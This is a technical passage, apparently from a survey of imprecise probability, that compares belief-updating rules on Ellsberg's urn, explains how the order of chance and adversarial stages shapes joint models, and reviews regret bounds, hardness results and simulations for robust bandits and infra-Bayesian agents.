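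In Ellsberg's urn, maximum likelihood keeps only the distribution with sixty black balls, so it gives red 1/3 and black 2/3, as Dempster's conditioning does. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the two rules always agree for preferences that both a capacity and a credal set can represent, that is, for cores of 2-monotone capacities. By the sorting argument, some distribution in the core gives both Eᶜ and A∪Eᶜ their lowest probabilities. Subtracting the first probability from the second and dividing by V(E) gives Dempster's v₁(A). The geometric rule instead conditions only the distributions that gave the observation its lowest probability. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel consider an off-event payoff of 1 more sensible than 0 if an agent doesn't care what happens outside E.

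Kovach's credal set is smaller than the core of its lower probability, and for this set an off-event payoff of 1 no longer gives maximum likelihood. The update keeps corner 2 as an a-measure with weights of 2/3 on red and 2/9 on blue and a constant of 1/9. The constant makes corner 2 less likely to be the worst case, and it is larger the lower the probability that corner 2 gave to the announcement. A bet on red is now worth 1/2 and a bet on blue 1/3. Kovach's solution is partial Bayesian updating, which keeps the distributions whose probability for the observation is at least some fraction of the highest. With a fraction of 1/2, the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.75, so the player also prefers red.

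Ellsberg's urn illustrates the standard complaint about Dempster's conditioning. Drawing a single ball that is not yellow hardly shows that the urn has no yellow balls, yet the rule gives the probabilities that would be correct if we had learned exactly that. The urn would then have to contain sixty black balls. Defenders of the rule could reply that the masses needn't describe an urn. If they come from Shafer's coded message, and an unrelated source rules out yellow, the chances of the two codes stay the same and the 2/3 assigned to "black or yellow" passes to black.

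Pires gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's defence of setting the payoff outside E to the best prize. Someone who does this acts as if they would have won that prize had E not occurred, so the update reflects their disappointment at the news. Gilboa and Schmeidler think this pessimism suits a person who dislikes uncertainty. Their defence is less convincing in a game where the player knows that yellow would have paid nothing.

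Because Dempster's conditioning uses fewer distributions, its bounds are never wider than those from conditioning every distribution. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tighter bounds lead to better bets. Simulated players watched a coin of unknown bias in 1,000 games of five tosses and could bet on the fifth toss of each game. Earlier work had found that players with wide credal sets learned more slowly and earned less than a Bayesian with a flat prior. Switching to Dempster–Shafer updating, with the same initial beliefs and decision rules, did not remove this disadvantage.

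Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating both handle complete ignorance badly. Suppose the credal set contains every distribution over a coin's bias, and the first toss lands heads. Full Bayesian updating conditions every distribution, which still allows the next toss almost any probability of heads, however many heads have come up. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distribution under which the coin always lands heads, after a single toss. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a rule that avoids these problems by also representing how confident a person is in each belief. New information then overturns only the conditional beliefs held with less confidence. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating are both special cases of this rule.

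Rules that respect plans are also open to objection, because they let a payoff that can no longer happen affect the choice. Two players who hold identical tickets and hear the same announcement may bet differently because yellow would have paid one of them and not the other. Hanany and Klibanoff, following Mark Machina, reply that someone who chooses IV over III already treats payoffs on different colours as connected, and that ignoring the connection after the announcement would abandon the preference that produced the plan. These rules are also harder to apply, because the agent must remember what it would have received on every outcome that has been ruled out.

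Kosoy's defence of dynamic consistency is more limited. Learning guarantees compare an agent's performance with what was achievable according to its prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that prior. But Kosoy allows that an earlier self may have good reason to trust the later self's judgement over its own, in which case the agent has no special reason to follow the old plan.

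## An unknown choice and a fair coin: why the order of stages matters

An adversary picks one of two options, x₁ or x₂, and someone tosses a fair coin. A player then receives 2 for x₁ with heads, 0 for x₁ with tails, and 1 for x₂ either way. The player knows nothing about how the adversary picks.

If the adversary has to pick before the toss, either option leaves the player with an average over the two faces, and the worst case is the smaller average:

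h(f) = min(½f(x₁H) + ½f(x₁T), ½f(x₂H) + ½f(x₂T)).

Both averages are 1, so the game is worth 1. If the adversary sees the coin first, they can pick x₂ after heads and x₁ after tails. The value is then the average of two minima:

h(f) = ½·min(f(x₁H), f(x₂H)) + ½·min(f(x₁T), f(x₂T)) = ½·1 + ½·0 = ½.

| Event or payoff | Value, choice first | Value, coin first |
|---|---|---|
| heads | ½ | ½ |
| the adversary picks x₁ | 0 | 0 |
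| x₁ with heads, or x₂ with tails | ½ | 0 |
| the game above | 1 | ½ |

The third row is a guessing game, in which the adversary tries to avoid two of the four combinations. The adversary fails half the time if it has to guess before the toss, and never fails if it has seen the coin.

The coin-first model is a belief function, with mass ½ on {x₁H, x₂H} and ½ on {x₁T, x₂T}. The choice-first model is not even 2-monotone. The events {x₁H, x₂H} and {x₁H, x₂T} each have lower probability ½. Their union also has lower probability ½, because if x₁ is chosen, the coin lands tails with probability ½ and x₁T is outside the union. Their intersection {x₁H} has lower probability 0, so 2-monotonicity would require ½ + 0 ≥ ½ + ½, which is false. Each stage taken alone is a belief function: the unknown choice puts mass 1 on {x₁, x₂}, and the coin puts mass ½ on each face.

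The example of two fair coins with unknown correlation is equivalent to this one. Let x₁ mean that someone solders the coins so that they match, let x₂ mean that they solder them so that they differ, and let the toss decide the first coin. The payoff is the number of heads, whose Choquet integral was ½ instead of 1. In the coin-first version, someone looks at the first coin and then chooses how to place the second, so only the first coin is fair.

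### The semidirect product

Infra-Bayesian theory builds both joint models with one operation. Let h be an infradistribution over the results x of a first stage, and let K assign to each x an infradistribution K(x) over the results y of a second stage. Kosoy and Appel call K an infrakernel. On finite sets K can be any such assignment, while infinite sets need continuity conditions. The semidirect product of h and K gives a payoff f on pairs (x, y) the value

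(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(the function that sends x to K(x)(f(x, ·))).

To compute it, we find the worst-case value of the second stage for each x, then apply h to these values. When the adversary chooses first, h is the minimum over x₁ and x₂, and K(x₁) and K(x₂) are both the fair coin. When the coin comes first, h is the average over the two faces, and K is the minimum over x₁ and x₂ whichever face comes up.

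For credal sets, the joint set contains every distribution formed by taking a member P of the first set and, for each x separately, a member of K(x). This gives the adversary two pure strategies, x₁ and x₂, in the choice-first game and four in the coin-first game, where the adversary can respond differently to heads and tails. Two of the four ignore the coin, so the coin-first set contains the choice-first set, and the coin-first values are never higher.

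In both joint sets, the coin taken alone is fair and the choice taken alone may be anything. The coin-first set is the largest set with these properties, since it contains every distribution that gives heads probability ½. Describing the coin and the adversary separately therefore doesn't determine which stage comes first.

### Why belief functions put chance first

Since a belief function is a mixture of sharp infradistributions, chance first draws a set and the adversary then picks an outcome from it. Goubault-Larrecq (2007), in *An Introduction to Capacities, Games, and Previsions*, uses this to model cryptographic protocols in which the honest parties act at random and the attacker does as much harm as possible. In one of his examples, the program moves with probability 0.7 to a point where the attacker can choose state a or b, and with probability 0.3 to a point where the attacker can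 choose b, c or d. If state a leaks a secret, the attacker can cause the leak with probability 0.7. If state b leaks it instead, the attacker can always cause the leak. Goubault-Larrecq points out that his model puts the coin flip before the choice, unlike similar earlier models.

Goubault-Larrecq's *Continuous Capacities on Continuous State Spaces* (2007) argues in general that a random draw governed by a belief function amounts to a game in which the first move is random. *Probabilistic Powerdomains and Quasi-Continuous Domains* (2020) uses the same structure, with a strategy that picks one element from each set that may be drawn.

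The definitions also show which two-stage models are safe. Suppose the first stage is a single distribution p and every K(x) is the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity vₓ. The joint value is then the average of these Choquet integrals with weights p(x). This is the Choquet integral of

v(A) = the sum over x of p(x)·vₓ(Aₓ),

where Aₓ contains the second-stage results that put the pair in A. The 2-monotone inequality holds for every vₓ and therefore for the sum, and so do the inequalities of higher order.

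A second stage with no chance in it also preserves 2-monotonicity. Suppose the first stage has a 2-monotone capacity v, and after x the adversary can pick any y in a set Γ(x). The lower probability of A is then v(A*), where A* is the set of x such that (x, y) is in A for every y in Γ(x). Since (A∩B)* equals A*∩B* and (A∪B)* contains A*∪B*, the 2-monotone inequality carries over from v. It therefore still holds when chance is followed by two adversary choices in a row. It can fail when a genuine lottery follows an adversary's choice, as in the choice-first game.

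### The same problem in programming languages

According to nLab's page *nonlinear probability theory*, computer scientists arrive at imprecise probability and infra-Bayesianism when they combine random choices with choices that a program leaves open. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) write both kinds of choice as commands. One command tosses a fair coin, and the other draws a ball labelled true or false from an urn of unknown composition.

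The first program draws once from an unknown urn and then tosses the coin. If the ball is marked "true", the result is red. If it is marked "false", the result is green after heads and blue after tails. The credal set is the line segment from certain red to an even lottery between green and blue. The second program tosses the coin first, then draws from one urn after heads and a different urn after tails. This adds two corners to the set, an even lottery between red and green and one between red and blue.

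These are the choice-first and coin-first games with x₂H and x₂T merged into a single outcome, red. The first set is also the hypothesis from the chess example that the players are equally strong, with red for a draw, and the second is the core of the first set's lower probability. So the two programs give every event the same lower probability, but they differ on the payoff of 2 on green, 0 on blue and 1 on red, which is worth 1 under the first and ½ under the second.

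Two ordinary rules for rewriting programs would together make the two programs equal. The first lets a programmer swap two independent draws or add an unused draw. The second lets a programmer move a draw that occurs in both branches of an "if" statement to before the statement, or back again. Starting from the first program, one can swap the urn draw with the coin flip and then move the urn draw into both branches. Each branch now has its own urn draw, which one can rename separately. Adding an unused draw to each branch and moving both draws back out gives the second program.

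In the usual account, where each program denotes a convex set of distributions, the swap is the faulty step. For ordinary probabilities, averaging over the coin and then over another independent draw gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order, by Fubini's theorem. A minimum and an average don't commute in this way. Tobias Fritz makes this point in a comment under *Imprecise Probabilities* by González-Bravo and López (2024). He and Pedro Terán had considered whether nonlinear expectations fit into Markov categories, a general framework for probability in which the order of independent steps doesn't matter, and concluded that they don't, because Fubini's theorem fails.

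Liell-Cock and Staton keep both rewriting rules by giving each unknown choice a name. Two commands with the same name draw from the same urn, so renaming the variable in one branch no longer creates a second urn. They prove that composing programs this way gives a credal set contained in the one from ordinary composition, because a named choice must be the same after every intermediate result. They also prove that treating any more programs as equal would either equate different credal sets or break the rules. The semidirect product instead gives up the freedom to reorder stages, so their order records who knows what.

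### Other operations on capacities

Merging two outcomes into one is an example of a pushforward. A function g from outcomes X to outcomes Y turns an infradistribution h on X into one on Y, which gives each function f on Y the value h(f∘g), where (f∘g)(x) = f(g(x)). If h comes from a capacity v, the new capacity gives an event B the value v(g⁻¹(B)), where g⁻¹(B) is the set of outcomes that g sends into B. *Equilibrium under uncertainty with fuzzy payoff* (2020) uses the same rule for games in which players' beliefs are capacities. Since g⁻¹ preserves unions and intersections, the new capacity satisfies the monotonicity inequalities of every order that v satisfies. The event "f∘g ≥ t" is g⁻¹ of the event "f ≥ t", so the Choquet integral of f under the new capacity equals that of f∘g under v. In Ellsberg's urn, someone who can't tell red from black has mass 1/3 on "dark" and 2/3 on "dark or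 yellow".

The mixture p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₂ of two capacities satisfies any monotonicity inequality that both v₁ and v₂ satisfy, and its Choquet integral is the same mixture of their Choquet integrals.

The union of two belief functions can fail to be 2-monotone. The union of two hypotheses, meaning that one or the other is true, has the value min(h₁(f), h₂(f)). The choice-first game is the union of two single distributions, a fair coin paired with x₁ and a fair coin paired with x₂. Even though these are very simple belief functions, their union is not 2-monotone.

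A union of two distinct distributions P and Q is the core of a 2-monotone capacity exactly when P and Q differ on only two outcomes. If they do, the worst case puts the disputed probability on whichever of the two outcomes pays less, so the union is a belief function. Conversely, if the union is such a core, its only corners are P and Q, so by the swapping argument used for affine sets, one swap of neighbouring outcomes leads from P to Q and changes only two probabilities. Two forecasters who disagree only about how to divide 0.3 between sun and cloud therefore give a belief function, but the walking-tour guide's forecasters disagree about all three kinds of weather, so their union is not the core of a 2-monotone capacity.

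The intersection of two credal sets can also fail to be 2-monotone, as the two coins showed. Combining separate quantities under an assumption of independence is another common way to lose 2-monotonicity. Destercke (2013), in *Independence and 2-monotonicity*, considers three definitions of independence for credal sets and shows that the joint models usually lose the property even if each part has it. The strictest definition, strong independence, multiplies every member of one set by every member of the other. The choice-first model of the unknown choice and the fair coin is an example, and so is the model of the two eggs from Hill Farm. Destercke also proposes a larger joint model that contains the joint models from two of the definitions.

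### Working backwards

Losing 2-monotonicity in the joint model matters less for planning than one might expect. Suppose a player can spin the earlier fairground wheel up to twice. The operator may change the sectors between spins, but no sector may cover more than half the wheel. After the first spin, the player can take a cash offer or spin again for a prize.

| First spin | Cash offer | Prizes for a second spin on a, b, c | Worst-case value of spinning | Better option |
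|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 12, 8, 0 | 4 | spin |
| b | 5 | 18, 6, 0 | 3 | take the cash |
| c | 4 | 14, 10, 2 | 6 | spin |

The worst wheel puts ½ on each of the two lowest prizes, so the value of spinning after a is (8 + 0)/2 = 4. The other two rows are computed the same way, so the three sectors of the first spin are worth 4, 5 and 6. The worst first wheel puts ½ on a and ½ on b, so a ticket for the whole game is worth 4.5. Each step requires one lower expectation over three outcomes, which we can compute by sorting them by value. A player who assumed equal sectors would spin after b, because the average prize of 8 exceeds the cash offer of 5.

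Working backwards finds the best plan because h is monotone. Raising the value of one sector never lowers the value of the game, so the player can pick the better option for each sector separately. The player also has no reason to change the plan after the first spin. A player who has landed on b could face any wheel the rule allows, whatever would have happened on a or c, so the off-event payoffs that mattered in Ellsberg's urn don't matter here. Epstein and Schneider call joint sets of this kind rectangular.

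The joint model of the two spins is not 2-monotone. Let A be the event that the second spin lands on a or b. Let B be the event that it lands on a or b if the first spin was a, and on b or c otherwise. A and B each have lower probability ½, so 2-monotonicity would require the lower probabilities of their union and intersection to sum to at least 1. The union excludes only "a, then c" and has lower probability ¾, while the intersection has lower probability 0, so the sum is only ¾. If the player valued the plan in the table with one Choquet integral over all nine results of the two spins, they would get 3.75. They would then turn down a ticket priced at 4, although the plan earns at least 4.5 on average whatever the operator does.

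| Payoff levels | Lower probability of reaching them | Two sectors the worst first wheel uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | ¾ | a, with b or c |
| 2 to 5 | ½ | a and c |
| 5 to 8 | ¼ | b, with a or c |
| above 8 | 0 | a and b |

A first wheel with only a and c is the worst one for levels between 2 and 5, but not for levels between 5 and 8. The single integral combines the worst cases from both ranges, as it did with the two coins. Working backwards avoids this because it fixes one wheel for each spin before adding up payoffs.

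Working backwards also saves a great deal of computation. Twelve spins have 531,441 possible sequences, and a capacity on them assigns a number to each of 2⁵³¹⁴⁴¹ events. If the offers depend only on the number of spins so far and the last sector, working backwards takes 34 lower expectations over three outcomes. In a game without an end, the player can repeat the backward step until the values settle. A crisp h is a minimum of averages, so if two sets of sector values differ by at most d, their worst-case averages also differ by at most d. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, every repetition shrinks the error by at least 10%, and 44 repetitions bring it below 1% of its original size.

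### One wheel for both spins

This method depends on the operator being able to change the wheel. If the same unknown wheel is used for both spins, the adversary has to choose it before any chance event, as in the choice-first game. For the plan in the table, the worst fixed wheel has half its area on b and half on c. Landing on b then gives 5, and landing on c gives (10 + 2)/2 = 6, so the plan is worth 5.5 instead of 4.5.

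If the first spin lands on a, the worst wheel for the second puts probability half on b and half on c, but that wheel never lands on a. An operator who can change the wheel between spins can switch to it after a, and one who can't has to choose a single compromise. In Liell-Cock and Staton's notation, two spins of the same wheel would use the same named choice.

A semidirect product can still express the fixed wheel by adding a first stage in which the adversary picks the sector sizes, followed by two spins that are pure chance. But the player doesn't see the result of that first stage, so working backwards from the visible sectors alone no longer gives the exact value. 4.5 is still a valid guarantee, because an operator who may change the wheel may also leave it alone.

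## Choosing arms when each hypothesis is a credal set: which structure makes learning tractable

The player who planned two spins of the fairground wheel knew the rule that bound the operator. Often a player does not know the rule and can learn it only by playing. Learning theorists call a repeated choice among options with uncertain rewards a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and the options arms.

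In a robust bandit, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. An adversary fixes the true hypothesis h* at the start. In each of T rounds the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from it and collects a reward r(x, y). The learner knows the reward function and the list of hypotheses but not h*.

Write v*(x) for the lower expectation of the reward on arm x under h*, and V* for the largest v*(x) over all arms. The regret after T rounds is

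R_T = T·V* − the learner's expected total reward.

V* is the most that someone who knew h* could guarantee per round. Regret can be negative if the adversary's choices are better for the learner than the worst case. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round tends to zero.

When there are few arms, the form of the credal sets hardly matters. Exp3, an algorithm for bandits with arbitrary rewards, earns almost as much as the best single arm, with a shortfall of order √(KT), up to logarithms, for K arms over T rounds. The best arm under h* earns at least V* per round on average whatever the adversary does, so the regret has the same bound. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) uses this reduction for finitely many arms, and it works for any credal sets, including those defined by capacities. But if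 each arm is a setting of twenty on/off switches, there are about a million arms, and over a million rounds the bound is no better than the trivial one. With that many arms, the learner has to use what it learns about one arm to judge the others.

### One unknown number

Suppose one arm is a draw from an urn like Ellsberg's. A fixed share θ of the balls is red, but the player doesn't know θ. The operator may recolour the other balls black or yellow before every draw. Red pays 10, yellow 4 and black 0. The credal set is defined by p(red) = θ, so it is affine and, as in Ellsberg's urn, the core of a belief function. The draw is worth 10θ in the worst case, so it beats a second arm that pays a sure 3 when θ is above 0.3.

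The player can estimate θ by counting red balls. With θ = 0.4, the standard error after 100 draws is about 0.05, whatever the operator does with the other balls. The player can also treat the urn as an ordinary slot machine by recording a reward of 0 for every ball that isn't red. The recorded reward has a fixed mean of 10θ and never exceeds the real reward, so the usual regret bound for a standard bandit algorithm still holds.

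Suppose the fairground wheel replaces the urn, and the largest share a sector may have is an unknown number c instead of ½. For each c, the credal set is the core of a 2-monotone capacity that gives each pair of sectors 1 − c and each single sector 1 − 2c, or 0 if 1 − 2c is negative. This capacity isn't a belief function when c is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3. With prizes of 9, 6 and 0, a spin is worth 6(1 − c) when c is at least ½, and it beats a sure payment of 2 as long as c is below 2/3.

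If the operator keeps the sectors equal for a thousand spins, the results fit every c from 1/3 to 1, and the player learns nothing about c. This does no harm while the sectors stay equal, because the player then averages 5 per spin. The average can fall below 2 only if the worst sector comes up more than two thirds of the time, which is evidence that c exceeds 2/3. If it does, the player should take the sure payment.

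The same reasoning covers any number of different bets on the wheel. The player estimates c as the smallest value consistent with the results, picks the best bet for that c and holds it for n spins. Suppose the average reward falls short of the promised value by more than the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. Then some sector has come up more often than the estimate allows, by an amount proportional to the shortfall, and the estimate rises. It can rise by at most 2/3 in total, so these shortfalls add regret of order n. Sampling error adds about T/√n more. With n near T^(2/3), the regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

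### Regret bounds for affine hypotheses

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the thesis in which Kosoy introduced the framework, proves a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, under four conditions. The bound holds even for infinitely many arms.

- Each credal set restricts only the mean of the outcome. For finitely many outcomes this costs nothing, because one can code each outcome as a corner of a simplex, and the mean is then the distribution itself.
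- The restriction consists of linear equations, so the allowed means form an affine set.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a bounded rate.
- For each arm, the equations are linear in the unknown parameters of the hypothesis. They may depend on the arm in any continuous way, but every arm needs at least one allowed mean and none of the equations may be redundant.

Kosoy illustrates this with a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The expected number of trips from one neighbourhood to the beach or the cinema is fixed but unknown. The split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and the model leaves it unspecified, like the split between black and yellow in the urn.

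The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It finds the one that predicts the highest worst-case value, plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set, and repeats. The learner earns at least V* if rewards reach the predicted value, and otherwise the shortfall rules out hypotheses.

The bound is of order (R/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√T, where D_Z is the number of unknown parameters, D_W is the number of equations, R measures the size of the hypotheses' coefficients, and S is the sine of the angle at which the affine set meets the boundary of the outcome space. When S is small, a small error about the equation can cause a much larger error about the worst outcome. For example, suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the allowed set is a horizontal chord. At height 1 the chord is a single point, but at height 0.98 it reaches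 0.2 to either side, so an error of 0.02 about the equation can cause an error of 0.2 about the worst outcome. Fixing the probability of one event gives S = 1, the best possible value. Fixing the probabilities of k logically independent events gives S of at least 1/k. Kosoy also proves that some dependence on R and S is unavoidable.

Regret grows only logarithmically in T if the class has a gap, which roughly means that whenever a wrong but more promising hypothesis would lead the learner to a worse arm, its predictions for that arm are at least a fixed distance from the true ones.

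### Equations and inequalities

Without sampling noise, it is easy to see how the equations help learning. Suppose outcomes have 50 coordinates and the true hypothesis is one unknown linear equation. Any point on a line through two allowed outcomes also satisfies the equation, as does any point on a plane through three. The learner can therefore value each arm by its worst outcome within the flat set spanned by all outcomes seen so far. This set lies inside the set of allowed outcomes, so the values are optimistic. An outcome inside the flat set gives at least the reward the learner expected, and an outcome outside it adds a dimension, which can happen at most 50 times.

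When a hypothesis constrains the mean outcome by an inequality, a surprising outcome shows the learner only that one more point satisfies it. In a simplified form of Kosoy's main example, outcomes lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. An arm is a direction x, and the reward is x·y, the distance that the outcome y extends in that direction. Under the hypothesis u, the mean outcome satisfies u·y ≤ ½. The best arm is −u, which guarantees a mean reward of at least −½. For any arm x more than 60° away from −u, the adversary can choose the outcome −x, which gives a reward of −1. The learner then learns only that u is not within 60° of −x. In 50 dimensions this excludes fewer than one direction in 10,000, so more than half of the directions remain after 5,000 failures. Kosoy proves that regret in such a family is at least of order T^((d−3)/(d−1)), which is about T^0.96 for d = 50.

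A capacity also imposes inequalities, of the special form P(B) ≥ v(B). A counting argument shows that even belief functions can be this hard to learn. Suppose a player names 100 of 200 numbers, a lottery draws one of the 200, and the player wins 1 if the draw is not among the named numbers. The operator's only constraint is that the draw must fall in a certain set A of 100 numbers, unknown to the player, with probability at most ¾. The credal set is the core of the belief function with mass ¼ on the set of numbers outside A and ¾ on the set of all 200.

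Naming A guarantees a winning chance of ¼. Every other list guarantees nothing, because the operator can draw a number that is on the list but outside A. The operator can also keep A hidden by drawing at random from the player's list, which the rule allows unless the list shares at least 76 numbers with A. The player then loses every round and learns only that the overlap was below 76. Each list rules out about one in 13 trillion of the possible sets, so if every set A was equally likely at the start, the player has a better than even chance of losing the first six trillion rounds. The number of rounds needed to learn grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

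If the rule is "exactly ¾" instead of "at most ¾", the hypotheses are still belief functions, with mass ¾ on A and ¼ on the rest. But each one is now an equation, so Kosoy's bound applies. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order 200²·√T, a bound that grows only with the square of the number of outcomes. The belief-function property lets the player compute the value of a known hypothesis by sorting, but it doesn't help the player find out which hypothesis is true. The unknown bound c on the wheel didn't make learning hard because it was the only unknown number and every shortfall moved the player's estimate of it in the same direction.

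### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy's thesis does not bound computing time, and choosing the most promising hypothesis may itself be hard. Kosoy and Pathak look for a class in which a learner can achieve low regret in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem. In their class, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis has the form Cy + Bx + d = 0, where x is the arm, y is the mean outcome, and B, C and d are unknown. A version of the condition on S must also hold.

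Each arm x and a mean m allowed for it give a vector (1, x, m), and all these vectors lie in one unknown linear subspace L. Because of noise, the learner sees only averages of outcomes, so it cannot be certain that a new dimension belongs to L. Instead, it represents what it knows about L with an ellipsoid that it stretches as evidence arrives.

1. Start with a small ball of radius 1/√n as the ellipsoid.
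2. For each arm x, take as feasible the means m for which (1, x, m) lies in the ellipsoid. If some arm has no feasible mean, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its feasible means.
3. Play that arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the vector for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. Then return to step 2.

With high probability, the ellipsoid stays within a distance of order 1/√n of L, so the feasible means are nearly allowed and the arm values are at most slightly too low. Each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by a constant factor, which limits the number of stretches to order log n. A block that causes a stretch can add regret of order n. Any other block adds at most about 1/√n per round, because the learner had already allowed for its average outcome. The total regret is about n·log n + T/√n,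 which is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, when n is near T^(2/3).

The second learner allows every outcome in the ball but adds a penalty to those far outside the ellipsoid, and it picks the arm with the highest penalised worst case. After each round it recomputes the average outcome, and it ends the block as soon as the average is far enough outside for the number of rounds so far, instead of waiting for n rounds. A large deviation ends a block within a few rounds, while a small one takes longer to detect but adds less regret per round. The number of blocks is of order log T and each adds about √T regret, so the total is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. No learner can do better than √T in general, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that lower bound is known. Kosoy and Pathak report that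 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T after they gave it their notes.

Choosing an arm means maximising a minimum. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum over an auxiliary vector z, leaving a single maximisation over x and z. This problem isn't concave, because x and z are multiplied together, but it has only nine quadratic constraints for the first learner and six for the second, regardless of dimension. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that problems with a fixed number of such constraints can be solved to any accuracy in polynomial time. The balls are essential because each is one quadratic constraint in any dimension, while a cube in 100 dimensions has 200 faces.

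### Where the computation becomes hard

Small changes to this class make it intractable, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

| Change | Result | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard | the best arm reveals a maximum cut |
| Arms form a polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard | the best arm reveals a maximum cut |
| Arms form a simplex | still easy | Exp3 on the corners is enough |
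| The coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm | NP-hard | the best arm reveals the largest clique |
| Planning is easy for every known hypothesis | learning can still be NP-hard | low regret requires finding a clique |

In the first, second and fourth rows, finding the best arm is hard even if the learner knows the true hypothesis. The proof for the cube uses maximum cuts. A cut divides the points of a network into two groups, and a maximum cut has as many links as possible between the groups. An arm gives each point a number between −1 and 1, and its worst-case value rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links. The best arm gives each point either −1 or 1, so it describes a maximum cut. An efficient learner would solve this planning problem too. One could run it in simulation against the known hypothesis, with an adversary that always picks the worst outcome, and then pick at random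 one of the arms it played. If its regret is low, most of these arms are nearly the best.

A clique is a group of points that are all linked to one another. In the last row, both the hypotheses and the arms are groups of k points, and the best arm is the same group as the true hypothesis. The adversary can answer every round with the full list of links in a given network. This list is consistent with every hypothesis that is a clique of size k in that network, so a learner with low regret has to find such a clique from the list alone.

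The row on simplices matters most for ordinary credal sets, because the distributions on a finite set form a simplex. The hypotheses in that proof fix differences between two probabilities, as the equation p₁ = p₂ did for the chess players, and no capacity can express them. The affine hypotheses that 2-monotone capacities can express fix the probabilities of a partition's cells, and these can be easier to learn. Recording each outcome as the lowest prize in its cell, as the urn player did, gives an ordinary linear bandit if the partition is known, the arms form a ball, the prizes don't depend on the arm and the cell probabilities depend linearly on it. Kosoy and Pathak's learner solves that bandit in polynomial time.

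Neither Kosoy's thesis nor the paper with Pathak gives regret bounds or hardness results for the class of hypotheses given by capacities. The nearest case in Kosoy and Pathak is the smoothed adversary, which may pick any distribution whose density never exceeds a fixed limit. With finitely many outcomes and a uniform reference distribution, this is the wheel's rule pᵢ ≤ c. Earlier work on smoothed adversaries found efficient learners, given a subroutine that optimises over the hypotheses. But in that work the learner knows c, and its regret is measured against the best hypothesis in hindsight rather than a worst-case value. Kosoy and Pathak also cite regret bounds by Appel and Kosoy for a wider setting that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states, and note that these bounds do not address computing time.

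### Simulated agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built small infra-Bayesian agents and compared them with Bayesian ones. Their program stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, the corners of its set of minimal points. The update never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow. In four ordinary bandits, an agent with a single a-measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

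In one test, arm 1 wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. Each interval defines a belief function on "win" and "lose". Arm 1's belief function puts mass 0.3 on "win", 0.3 on "lose" and 0.4 on the pair. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees a win probability of at least 0.4. It outperformed Bayesian agents that had put all their prior weight on one corner of the allowed region, but the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

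Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the player's choice. The agent chose optimally at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew that accuracy and the payoffs from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment has two arms that win with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over the order but not over whether the world is risky, and it assumes the worse case. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. One kind always takes the arm with the highest expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

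| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% risky | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% risky | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
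| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% risky | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times as large. It did better only against a Bayesian agent whose prior was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. The better arm earns 0.4 more per round in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent took the worse arm 99 times, which fits runs of 100 rounds.

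This regret is measured against the best policy for the actual world. The same safe-world runs would show almost no regret against V*, the benchmark in Kosoy's bounds, because an agent that must allow for a trap can guarantee only 0.3 per round. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret remains linear and that their program handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. No state carries over between rounds, so the experiments don't test planning over several steps.

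### Which infradistributions the theory needs

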